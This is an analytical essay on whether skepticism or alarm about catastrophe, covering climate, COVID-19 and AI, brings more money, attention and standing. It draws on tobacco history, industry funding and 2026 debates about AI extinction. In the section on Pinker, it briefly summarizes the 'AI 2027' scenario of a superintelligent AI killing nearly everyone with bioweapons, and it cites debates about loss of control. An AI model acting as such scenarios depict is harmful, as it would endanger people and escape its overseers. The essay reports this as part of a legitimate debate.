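# Rewards for Skepticism about Catastrophic Risk

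## What counts as a reward for skepticism

A skeptic about catastrophic risk, whether right or wrong, publicly holds that a given disaster is much less likely, or would be much less severe, than the people raising alarm say. People on the alarm side publicly hold that the disaster is likely enough to call for strong action. People can gain or lose press attention, book sales, donors, public office or the respect of colleagues by taking either position. Whether skepticism brings more rewards than alarm, fewer, or about the same is disputed in at least three fields: climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). The dispute is hard to settle partly because people mean different things by skepticism and count different things as rewards.

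### What a skeptic may dispute

Some skeptics deny that the hazard exists. Others accept that it exists but think it is far less likely or far less severe than the alarm side claims. A third group accepts much of the alarm side's account of the danger but thinks the proposed remedy's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. People in this group are critics of a policy and need not be skeptics about the catastrophe, but opponents often lump them in with the others, and the same donors and audiences can reward them.

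Climate researchers have done the most to separate these positions. In 2004, Stefan Rahmstorf distinguished doubt that the planet is warming, doubt that humans are the cause, and doubt that the effects will do much harm. After running discussion groups with 47 members of the British public and a survey of 500, Capstick and Pidgeon (2013) argued in *What is climate change scepticism?* for a coarser split between "epistemic" skepticism about the physical facts and "response" skepticism about whether action will work. Response skepticism was more closely associated with a lack of concern about climate change, so a person can accept all of the science and still be unconcerned.

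Organized opposition to climate policy has shifted in the same way. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) sorted the claims in 255,449 documents from 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs into five groups: global warming isn't happening, humans aren't causing it, its effects aren't bad, the solutions won't work, and the science or the scientists are unreliable. In the early years, the think tanks made the last two kinds of claim about equally often. After 2008, when climate legislation became a real prospect in the United States, they consistently attacked the solutions more often than the science or the scientists.

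The best-known pandemic example is also mostly about the remedy. In *The Great Barrington Declaration* (October 2020), Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya, professors at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, argued against lockdowns. They wrote that the risk of death from COVID-19 was more than a thousand times higher in the old and infirm than in the young, that lockdowns were doing serious damage, and that people at low risk should live normally while governments protected the vulnerable. They did not deny that the virus was real. Someone who called it a hoax in 2020 was making a different kind of claim, though the same hostile headline could easily describe both.

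In AI, prominent people hold all of these positions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disputes the hazard itself and says he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, disputes the likelihood. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he grants that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but rejects the prediction of human extinction by 2030. Another common objection is about cost. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "Distraction Argument" for the claim that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms that AI is causing now. One person can hold several of these views. In Seoul in October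 2026, LeCun both called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing development, according to a Korean news report (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"*).

Labels in this area tend to imply a judgment of the views they describe. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) usefully reserve "denialism" for the view that AI poses no danger and "skepticism" for doubts about how large the danger is. But they write as people worried about AI risk, and they sort the skeptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved".

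The distinctions matter for rewards because the kind of doubt that is rewarded depends on who is paying. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes regulation as the last step in a process. Somebody notices a possible harm, researchers tie the harm to an industry's conduct, and then somebody shows that a remedy is practical and worth its cost. A company can try to influence any of these steps. For example, a firm that fears a carbon tax doesn't need anyone to deny that the planet is warming if an economist thinks the tax is wasteful.

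### Contrarian to whom?

A contrarian is someone who disagrees with most of a named group of experts. The word has no fixed meaning unless the group is named, and the three fields differ a good deal on this point.

A climate skeptic who doubts human-caused warming disagrees with most climate scientists. The Great Barrington Declaration objected to "the prevailing COVID-19 policies" of governments and health agencies. That was dissent from official policy, and it doesn't show how far the declaration departed from the views of other epidemiologists. By August 2023 the declaration's website reported about 937,000 signatures, though any concerned citizen could sign.

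For years, most machine-learning researchers were skeptical about extinction from AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), introducing their poll of experts in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, noted that some people were worried about superintelligent machines while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, still says that superintelligence is science fiction, but Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, presents that view as contrarian, because alarm had become the dominant discourse within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026. Forlini notes that LeCun is the only one of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning who is not deeply worried. Concern is hardly a dissenting view inside the leading AI companies, where 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real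 risk" that AI development will outrun human ability to understand or control the resulting systems. A majority of Americans also see some risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to a poll in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This doesn't quite prove that extinction skeptics are now a minority among researchers, because a researcher could want a slowdown for the sake of jobs or security and still think extinction very unlikely.

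A reward for skepticism can be a reward for dissent or for conformity. A columnist who gets airtime for contradicting climate scientists is rewarded for dissent. A young machine-learning researcher who won the approval of senior colleagues in 2015 by laughing at fears of killer robots was rewarded for agreeing with them. Evidence that the media favor contrarians is relevant only to the columnist's case.

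### Channels, penalties and the net incentive

A reward channel is a route by which a public position brings its holder a benefit. Each channel can also carry a loss.

| Channel | What a position can bring | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Interviews, quotations, opinion columns | Ridicule, hostile coverage, neglect |
| Sales | Book buyers, subscribers, speaking fees | Lost readers and invitations |
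| Patronage | Grants, fellowships, a host institution | Loss of funding, a name for being bought |
| Office | Advisory posts, government appointments | Dismissal, exclusion from committees |
| Professional standing | Prestige, promotion, collaborators | A stalled career, lost friends |

Patronage can be modest and open. The American Institute for Economic Research, the think tank that hosted the Great Barrington authors, says in its piece *The Great Barrington Declaration* that it is proud to have lent its campus and supported the doctors' right to speak. In computer science the patron is more often a company. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) argues that a single firm, or even one individual within it, can advance the careers of chosen researchers, and it describes the corresponding penalty as a "chilling effect" on everyone whose career the firm could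 affect.

Raising the alarm also brings rewards. Marcus writes that the people he calls Doomers are "fabulous at getting publicity", and puts their funding at perhaps close to a billion dollars. Jordan told Cerf that young employees who resign from AI companies in protest know they will attract attention. Both men are describing their opponents' rewards, which people generally find easier to see than their own. Marcus may also gain from attention, since he makes his point in a newsletter that invites readers to subscribe.

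The net incentive of a position is its rewards minus its penalties, for a given person at a given time. Showing that skeptics gain something therefore does not show that skepticism pays. The gain has to survive subtraction of the losses, and then comparison with what the same person would have netted on the other side. If R stands for rewards and C for costs, the advantage of skepticism over alarm is

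(R<sub>skeptic</sub> − C<sub>skeptic</sub>) − (R<sub>alarm</sub> − C<sub>alarm</sub>).

Nobody can observe both brackets for the same person, because nobody has both careers, and most anecdotes in this debate supply only one of the four terms. People can also stay silent, which for many is probably the option least harmful to them. The answer also depends on the person. A postdoctoral researcher on a one-year contract has far more to lose than a retired professor, who no longer needs a promotion.

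### How a reward can bend a debate

Suppose that one position does pay better. The extra pay can distort public discussion in three ways, and each leaves different traces.

People may state a belief more softly or more strongly than they hold it because of who is listening. Jacob Coxon is a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his public warning set off much of the alarm in September 2026. In a post that Marcus reproduces, he alleged that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Jordan suspects the industry of overstating its concern, and told Cerf that its calls for a slowdown are "theater" by people who know they will keep going. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His statement supports Coxon's account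 of what some staff believe, but it is little evidence of how executives choose their words.

To detect shading, a researcher needs to compare the same person's private and public views, using leaked messages, remarks made after retirement, or anonymous surveys set beside signed statements. Testimony against interest, meaning a statement that harms its speaker and brings no reward, is also good evidence of sincerity, but it is easy to misjudge. Jordan says that employees who resign in protest claim to be giving up money when they already hold their stock options. When many people shade their views at once, the group can fall into pluralistic ignorance, in which its members misjudge what most of the group believes.

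A second possibility is that people sincerely come to hold views that bring them rewards. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) draws on psychological research showing that people lean toward conclusions that serve them, and that even small favors make people of good character want to reciprocate. An anonymous survey cannot detect this, because people's private and public views now agree. A record of their opinions before and after the grant or job would reveal it, ideally with a comparison group of similar people who narrowly missed out.

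The third way is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some people are more likely to be heard or hired, even if nobody changes their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which companies choose from a varied pool of researchers, fund those whose views and methods already suit them, and don't interfere with their work. The researchers are sincere and their work may be sound. Funding leads to publications and publications lead to promotion, so the favored outlook becomes more common in the field. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) urges anyone who wants to limit industry influence to pay more attention to such subtle methods, because philosophers of science have mostly studied direct interference. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) similarly argues that selective support from platforms can skew the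 scientific record without any fraud.

Editors select as well. One result is false balance, coverage that gives two sides similar space although the evidence or expert opinion strongly favors one. Cook (2020) cites research in which highlighting even a small proportion of dissenters lowered the public's estimate of scientific agreement. Outlets may also filter differently. Swoboda and colleagues found that skepticism about AI catastrophe was widely covered in the media but hardly developed in scholarly journals. Researchers can test for selection by comparing the whole pool of people or messages with those that get through. Media researchers do this by measuring visibility, meaning how often a person or message appears. If the people who win airtime or grants held the same opinions beforehand, selection is the more likely explanation.

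Much of the available evidence does not distinguish between these mechanisms. Coan and colleagues compared the funding of 14 conservative think tanks with their output and found that those more dependent on ten key donors devoted a larger share of their claims to attacking climate science and the climate movement. The same correlation would appear if the staff wrote what the donors wanted to read, if they gradually came to agree with the donors, or if the donors chose think tanks that already agreed with them.

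### Why this matters for probabilities

Most people can't work out for themselves the chance that AI or an engineered virus will cause a catastrophe, so they rely on experts, and they hear only from the experts who get through the filters. A filter does little damage when experts nearly agree, but they disagree widely about extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal shows that AI experts' estimates for the next five years range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

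Selective quotation can change the average estimate readers see, even if nobody lies or is persuaded of anything. Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, and the other ten put it at 50%. The average is 5.9%. If journalists are nine times as likely to quote any one of the worried ten as any one of the others, readers see the two camps equally often, and the average of what they read is 25.5%. If journalists favor the other camp by the same factor, the average is about 1.6%. In general, readers see an average of Σwp / Σw, where p is each expert's estimate and w is how likely that expert is to be heard.

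*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 40–60%. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The audience chose to attend, which probably accounts for a good part of the gap. But the question wording and answer format also differed, the two groups came from different populations, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

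A survey of a whole field, with a high response rate, would remove most of the effect of editors choosing which views appear, and anonymity would remove most of the shading in what people say they believe. Neither would reverse changes that rewards had already made to people's beliefs, or correct for who chose to enter the field.

The question is whether the net incentive favors skepticism or alarm, for whom, and by which of these routes. There are three main answers. The first is that people are rewarded more for dismissing a catastrophe than for warning of one. The second is that alarm brings attention and money, while skeptics are penalized for their doubts. The third is that the incentives roughly cancel or, even where they don't, that they don't establish how large the danger is.

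## The view that dismissing catastrophe pays better

People who hold this view usually start with tobacco. In *Merchants of Doubt*, Oreskes and Conway (2011) describe a loose group of well-connected American scientists who spent about four decades disputing evidence that smoking causes cancer, that coal smoke causes acid rain, that industrial chemicals damage the ozone layer, and that greenhouse gases warm the planet. The two historians noticed the same few names recurring while they were working on other subjects.

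The most important figures are four physicists. Frederick Seitz had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences, Fred Singer had run the national weather satellite service, William Nierenberg had directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and Robert Jastrow had directed a NASA research institute. According to the book's introduction, reprinted by Truthout, none had particular expertise in health or the environment, and they did almost no original research on the issues they spoke about.

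### How the market for doubt worked

A cigarette maker facing lawsuits and regulation only had to keep open the question of whether smoking was safe, not prove that it was. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) traces this approach to a December 1953 meeting at New York's Plaza Hotel, where cigarette executives decided to call for more research instead of fighting the findings directly. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive later wrote. Doubt is much easier to produce than proof, since a scientist can always say truthfully that more research would help.

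The companies did need scientists to make their case. From 1979 to 1985 Seitz directed a program for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds that gave $45 million to researchers around the country, in the hope of producing helpful evidence and expert witnesses. That figure is not a measure of what Seitz himself earned. In the mid-1990s Singer coauthored a report attacking the Environmental Protection Agency over secondhand smoke, and a tobacco trade group paid for it through a think tank. A 1993 handbook called *Bad Science* listed credentialed experts whom a company or think tank could call for a negative quotation.

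Journalists then passed the doubt on, often treating it as one side of a scientific debate. Oreskes told Hopkins (2014), in *Naomi Oreskes on the roots of climate change denial*, that reporters would name the scientific bodies that made up the majority and then write "however, some experts" without saying who they were or how many there were. The physicists also gained access to government. After Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg wrote a 1989 report questioning the evidence for global warming, the White House invited them to brief the administration, and President George H. W. Bush once called them "my scientists".

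The campaign also made life harder for people who raised the alarm. Ben Santer wrote the chapter on the human causes of warming in a 1995 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Seitz accused him in the *Wall Street Journal* of altering it to deceive the public, although Santer had made the changes in response to peer review, as the panel's rules required. The newspaper printed only part of his reply, and two weeks later it published another attack, by Singer. Santer spent a great deal of time defending his reputation, and his marriage ended. If this history is typical, doubters fare better partly because they can make life miserable for people who raise the alarm.

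### The version for AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, has drawn the parallel most directly. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which preceded his longer survey with Ambartsoumean, sorts skeptics into six types by the reasons he sees for their doubts:

- people with no training in AI safety, such as psychologists and web developers
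- AI researchers whose expertise lies in some other part of the field
- members of skeptics' organizations, who question everything as a matter of profession
- people who haven't read the literature
- people who have met only weak versions of the argument
- people with a conflict of interest or a bias

Yampolskiy argues that AI developers have a conflict of interest and find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe when their careers, funding, prestige and stock options depend on building it without obstruction. He says they fear that one concession will lead to costly safety requirements, and then to a moratorium or a ban. He adds that people tend to think disasters will happen to someone else, and that a machine that could outperform them may threaten their sense of their own worth. These other motives involve no money and are not plainly about rewards.

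He also records a "keep it quiet" argument among researchers, that public talk of AI risk could bring regulation or another "AI winter", a slump in funding like those the field has been through before. When Yampolskiy and a coauthor published a paper on how somebody might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them, worried that it might hurt funding for AI research. This is one anecdote from an interested party, but it is more direct than most of the evidence on motives, because the researchers raised funding themselves.

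Yampolskiy compares AI skepticism with the tobacco and oil companies' assurances, and with denial in history, medicine and biology. He thinks AI leaves less room for error than climate change, and likens a sudden jump to superintelligence to the planet warming by 100 degrees in a week. But he concedes that the evidence on future superintelligent systems is "not as strong", since nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. The comparison therefore holds up better for the motives than for the science, because researchers had been counting deaths from smoking for decades by the time Seitz and Singer disputed the harm.

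In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in which an industry says that regulation must wait for more evidence. They print three unlabeled quotations that are hard to tell apart and ask the reader to guess the sources. One comes from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper by Singer on climate, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about AI regulation.

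Casper and colleagues also examined *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argues that governments should have strong evidence before committing to heavy regulation. Five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta and cofounders of several AI companies, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The article later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but without details. Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as a single group.

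Reassurance also suits people who have no stake in a company. Oreskes says the Australian politician Nick Minchin admitted to her that he didn't want the heavy government intervention in the market that he thought action on climate change would require. She calls this "implicatory denial", in which people reject a fact because they dislike what would follow from it. A person who enjoys using AI, or whose pension fund holds a lot of technology shares, could prefer a cheerful expert to a gloomy one for a similar reason.

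### The scarcity argument

The economic case for this view can be put in three steps:

1. The demand for doubt comes from a small number of very rich buyers.
2. Few people with relevant credentials are willing to supply it.
3. Therefore each of them can command a high price, in money, attention or access.

The argument is easiest to see with press attention. Suppose that 97 of 100 experts accept a hazard and three doubt it, and that reporters always quote one person from each side. Each doubter then has a one in three chance of being quoted, and each of the other experts has a one in 97 chance, so a doubter gets about 32 times as much attention. If a share s of the experts are doubters, a doubter gets (1 − s)/s times as much attention as another expert. This ratio falls to about 2.3 when 30% are doubters and to 1 when half are. When more than half are doubters, quoting both sides favors the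 experts who accept the hazard.

Demand for dismissing the harms of tobacco clearly came from a few rich buyers. In AI the money is certainly concentrated too, but there are evidently rich buyers on both sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by a small group of AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections in the United States. That total includes money from Anthropic, which backs Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards. The rival network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million in a New York primary against Alex Bores, a sponsor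 of AI safety legislation, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt estimates that a few philanthropists have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI, according to Fortune (2025).

These political groups spend money to win votes for or against particular laws rather than to spread doubt, and a company can win those votes without hiring skeptics. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes former policymakers going on to work for or advise major AI companies, and public officials owning shares in companies they regulate.

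Kayser-Bril goes further and argues that AI executives have abandoned the tobacco strategy. In his version of the Distraction Argument, they warn of extinction to head off regulation of present harms. He offers little evidence of that motive beyond the timing and the fact that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe one. But no cigarette company ever gave a comparable warning about its product, which seriously weakens the assumption that the AI industry as a whole wants to pay for doubt about catastrophe.

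The wider public doesn't seem eager for reassurance about AI either. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and observers told him that the networks had realized how far the public had soured on AI. Much of the public's anger was about data centers and jobs, so it is stronger evidence of weak demand for good news about AI in general than for reassurance about extinction.

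Credentialed doubters seem to have been scarce on climate. The same physicists appear in disputes over cigarettes, ozone and warming, probably because specialists would not take the job, although the physicists' own enthusiasm would also explain the pattern. In AI, skeptics were long the majority. In 2009 a panel of the field's main professional association was "overall skeptical" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. Yampolskiy himself blames such attitudes for AI safety having begun outside academia. If scarcity earns a premium, it should have gone at that time to the few credentialed people who were worried. Skeptics could have started to receive it only recently, as alarm spread.

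Technology companies can increase the supply of skeptics. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares their funding of universities with Big Tobacco's and lists finding "receptive academics" among the uses of such funding. Some buyers can also use influencers, who need no credentials, so a shortage of professors needn't raise the price they pay for skepticism. Model Republic, a group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, concluded in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote articles favorable to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers".

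**Does scarcity make the price high?** Not necessarily, even if the first two steps hold. Let p be what a sponsor pays an expert, b the satisfaction and other benefits the expert gets from speaking anyway, and c the cost in reputation and friendships. The expert speaks if

p + b ≥ c.

Suppose there are eight qualified doubters, and five of them would speak for free because b is already larger than c. A sponsor who needs only five experts doesn't have to pay anyone. A sponsor who needs all eight must pay enough to persuade the most reluctant, who might lose $200,000 in future earnings. If everyone gets that same fee, the most reluctant expert breaks even, while the five who would have spoken for free each gain $200,000. So a fee can be high and still leave no net gain for anyone who needed it to speak. The fee may also be lower when there are only a few sponsors, or one trade association acting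 for all of them, because they don't have to bid against each other.

The argument explains quite well why a few willing scientists got so much attention and access in the tobacco and climate campaigns. It doesn't show that they were highly paid, and its first two steps are doubtful for AI during most of the period in question.

### Unpaid skeptics, a loaded analogy and the word "denial"

Most skeptics take no industry money and believe what they say. Oreskes largely agrees. She told Hopkins that Seitz received a lot of tobacco money, but she doesn't think he did it for the money and puts more weight on ideology and ego. In *America’s Toxic Romance With the Free Market*, an interview in The Nation, she describes the merchants of doubt as believers in free markets who feared that government involvement in the economy would lead to socialism. She also acknowledges that many of the later climate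 skeptics online were self-motivated amateurs. On AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say that they cannot in good faith comment on whether a skeptic has an ulterior motive, which is hard to reconcile with their stated aim to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics".

Sincerity is a good answer to a charge of bribery but a weaker one to the view that doubt is rewarded, because a sponsor can select people who already sincerely doubt the risk. Seitz's convictions may have been entirely his own, but the briefing at the White House was still a reward for them.

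The comparison with tobacco also assumes what it needs to prove. Everyone now knows that smoking kills, so the tobacco doubters look like villains from the first page. Nobody has that hindsight about AI. A company facing expensive regulation has much the same reason to fund doubt whether the hazard is real or imaginary. In terms of probability,

odds after seeing funded doubt = odds before × P(funded doubt | real hazard) / P(funded doubt | no hazard).

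If companies fund doubt equally often in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. *Merchants of Doubt* is mostly about hazards that turned out to be real, so it can't show how often industries paid for doubt and were right. The three matching quotations in Casper and colleagues have the same problem, since someone who was right to ask for more evidence would have used the same words. Oreskes has a better test, which is for journalists to ask about an expert's training, publications on the subject and funding. She considers Seitz's lack of any peer-reviewed article on climate change the most relevant fact. AI skeptics do much better on that test, since many of them have spent their careers in the field.

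Finally, the word "denial" can discourage honest disagreement. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". Yet when skeptics reply that most AI researchers aren't worried, he answers that truth isn't decided by vote, which is inconsistent with using consensus to define denial. To his credit, he says that healthy skepticism kept early AI researchers honest about their wild predictions, and he discloses that as a safety researcher he would benefit if his field flourished. But one of the remedies he repeats from others is to "create reputation costs" for people who spread misinformation about superintelligence.

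Such costs would raise c for everyone with doubts, including those who are careful and right. Skeptics with no sponsor, for whom p is zero, would fall silent first. A company could raise its fees to keep its own experts talking, so paid experts would make up a larger share of the skeptics still speaking in public.

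## The view that alarm pays better and skeptics are punished

The best-known case that alarm is rewarded more than skepticism starts with audiences instead of sponsors. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues that news gives people too dark a picture of the world because it reports events. Bad things can happen in an afternoon, while good things usually build up over decades or consist of nothing happening, such as a war that doesn't break out. People then judge how common a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability bias.

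Pinker also thinks that gloom improves a speaker's standing. In an essay adapted from the book, he describes a "market among social commentators for gravitas", in which people who spread fear look serious and responsible while measured people look complacent and naive. The book cites experiments in which readers thought a critic who panned a book was more competent than one who praised it. Pinker also points to a private reward, quoting the writer Eric Zencey's remark that a person who expects the end of the world can feel that their own life has historical meaning. The rewards can be financial too, since wealthy technologists have funded several institutes to look for new threats to humanity's existence.

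These pressures matter more for catastrophes than for ordinary risks because there is so little data to correct for them. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often civilization ends, so Pinker says that a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". He thinks people's biases and the market for gravitas then push the number up. He is right that these estimates are subjective, but a skeptic's one in a million has no more data behind it than a worried person's one in ten, and the wish to please an audience could lower an estimate just as easily as raise it. Pinker's argument therefore also requires that audiences prefer high numbers.

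Pinker's favorite example is the fear that the Y2K bug would make computers fail on January 1, 2000, because old programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Governments and companies spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong, even in countries and small businesses that had made no preparations. The programmers still took credit for averting a disaster, which suggests that a person can raise a false alarm and keep a good reputation. Pinker grants that some of the software did need fixing.

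Pinker begins *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (*Quillette*, November 2026) with "AI 2027", a scenario in which a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. One of its coauthors is the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, whose estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have ranged from one in five to one in three. The essay applies Pinker's older complaint about subjective numbers to a specific, current forecast. But whether that forecast is credible is a separate question from whether forecasters gain by making it.

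### How praise can turn concern into alarm

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who cofounded Google's deep-learning group, has a more detailed account of how rewards could change what people believe without anyone lying. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the 2024 Halloween letter in his newsletter The Batch, he asked why some people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction. He says he has seen people start with mild statements about the dangers, receive some attention or praise, and then say something stronger. After a few steps, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said.

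Ng also lists more direct motives:

- A company can ask for rules that burden its competitors, including those that release open models for anyone to download.
- An entrepreneur can impress investors with a technology so powerful that it might destroy the world.
- A company or a legislator can pose as the one who will keep everybody safe.
- A business that helps AI developers comply with regulations gains customers when there are more regulations.

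The account of gradual escalation is plausible, but Ng names nobody who went through it and doesn't say how many did. AI also improved a great deal over the same years, so someone simply following the evidence might have grown more alarmed too. Applause could also lead a skeptic who called a scenario unlikely to call it absurd the next time.

Ng writes that any specific person's motives are "hard to guess" and that he would rather argue about policies. He also says he strongly favors open source, which gives him a stake in the regulations he criticizes.

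### Extinction as advertising

Ng's point about investors became a common charge in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower development. The science writer Philip Ball suggested that alarmism might become "a kind of salesmanship", since a technology that can end civilization must be very powerful (Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*). In *The Intercept*, Lennard put more weight on the charge that the warnings distract from AI's existing harms (Lennard (2026), *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*). She found the timing suspicious because the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing.

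Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, uses Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour says the talk of extinction hasn't hurt business and can also help it by supporting the argument that, if somebody is bound to build the dangerous machine, conscientious people had better build it first and will need a great deal of money. Such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015.

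Most of these writers do not accuse anyone of lying. Ball and Seymour think Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic employee who backed him, meant what they said, and Lennard says the executives' real beliefs don't matter to her argument. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball suggests that the industry has promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now believes it. Marx (2026) is blunter in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, saying such stories generate press and impress potential investors.

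Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) is the fullest reply. He points out that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when Amodei didn't work in technology. Months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Alexander adds that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at AI conferences, more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher.

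This is convincing evidence that the companies didn't invent the worry, but weaker evidence about whether they now profit from it, because a belief can be old, sincere and good for sales. Alexander's examples of people who left are more useful on that question. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Such an agreement covers every kind of criticism, not just warnings about danger, but a company that wanted its staff to frighten the public would be unlikely to make it expensive for them to speak.

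AI advertisements also give little support to the view that alarm pays better. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that an alarmist warning can work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it to. But when Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials, the themes were empowerment and efficiency. Companies promoted AI as a way to organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, some hint of it would probably have appeared in the commercials.

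The evidence about investors is mixed. The Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 147 points on the Monday after the executives' calls for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) reported that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost more than 3%, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Investors seem to have been working out who would save money if companies built fewer data centers. They were reacting to the proposed slowdown, which doesn't show what they thought of the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that critics accused most often, had no publicly traded shares at the time.

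Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares supports both sides. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risk factors, compared with 38 pages in the filing of its rival SpaceX. The company told investors that if its models advanced faster than its safety measures, regulators might intervene and its reputation and business might suffer. But the law requires companies to disclose risks, and lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. The founders' letter in the filing also promotes AI, describing it as harnessing "cognition itself".

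For years, most other companies with AI to sell played down the risk of extinction, though they should have talked it up if doing so were good marketing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were more hysterical than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who may have gained more from the AI boom than anyone, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Altman grew more reassuring as OpenAI acquired customers, and said in November 2023 that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. OpenAI is probably the best example of alarm being used as marketing, but its history suggests that alarm was more useful for attracting founders and donors than for selling a product.

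Alexander also says that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". A company that convinces people its product may kill them invites them to ban it, and the title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* is an example of that response. Regulation could still help a large company if it hurt smaller rivals more. But Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, the 2024 California AI safety bill, which would be odd if they wanted regulation to protect them from competitors.

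### The skeptics nobody hears

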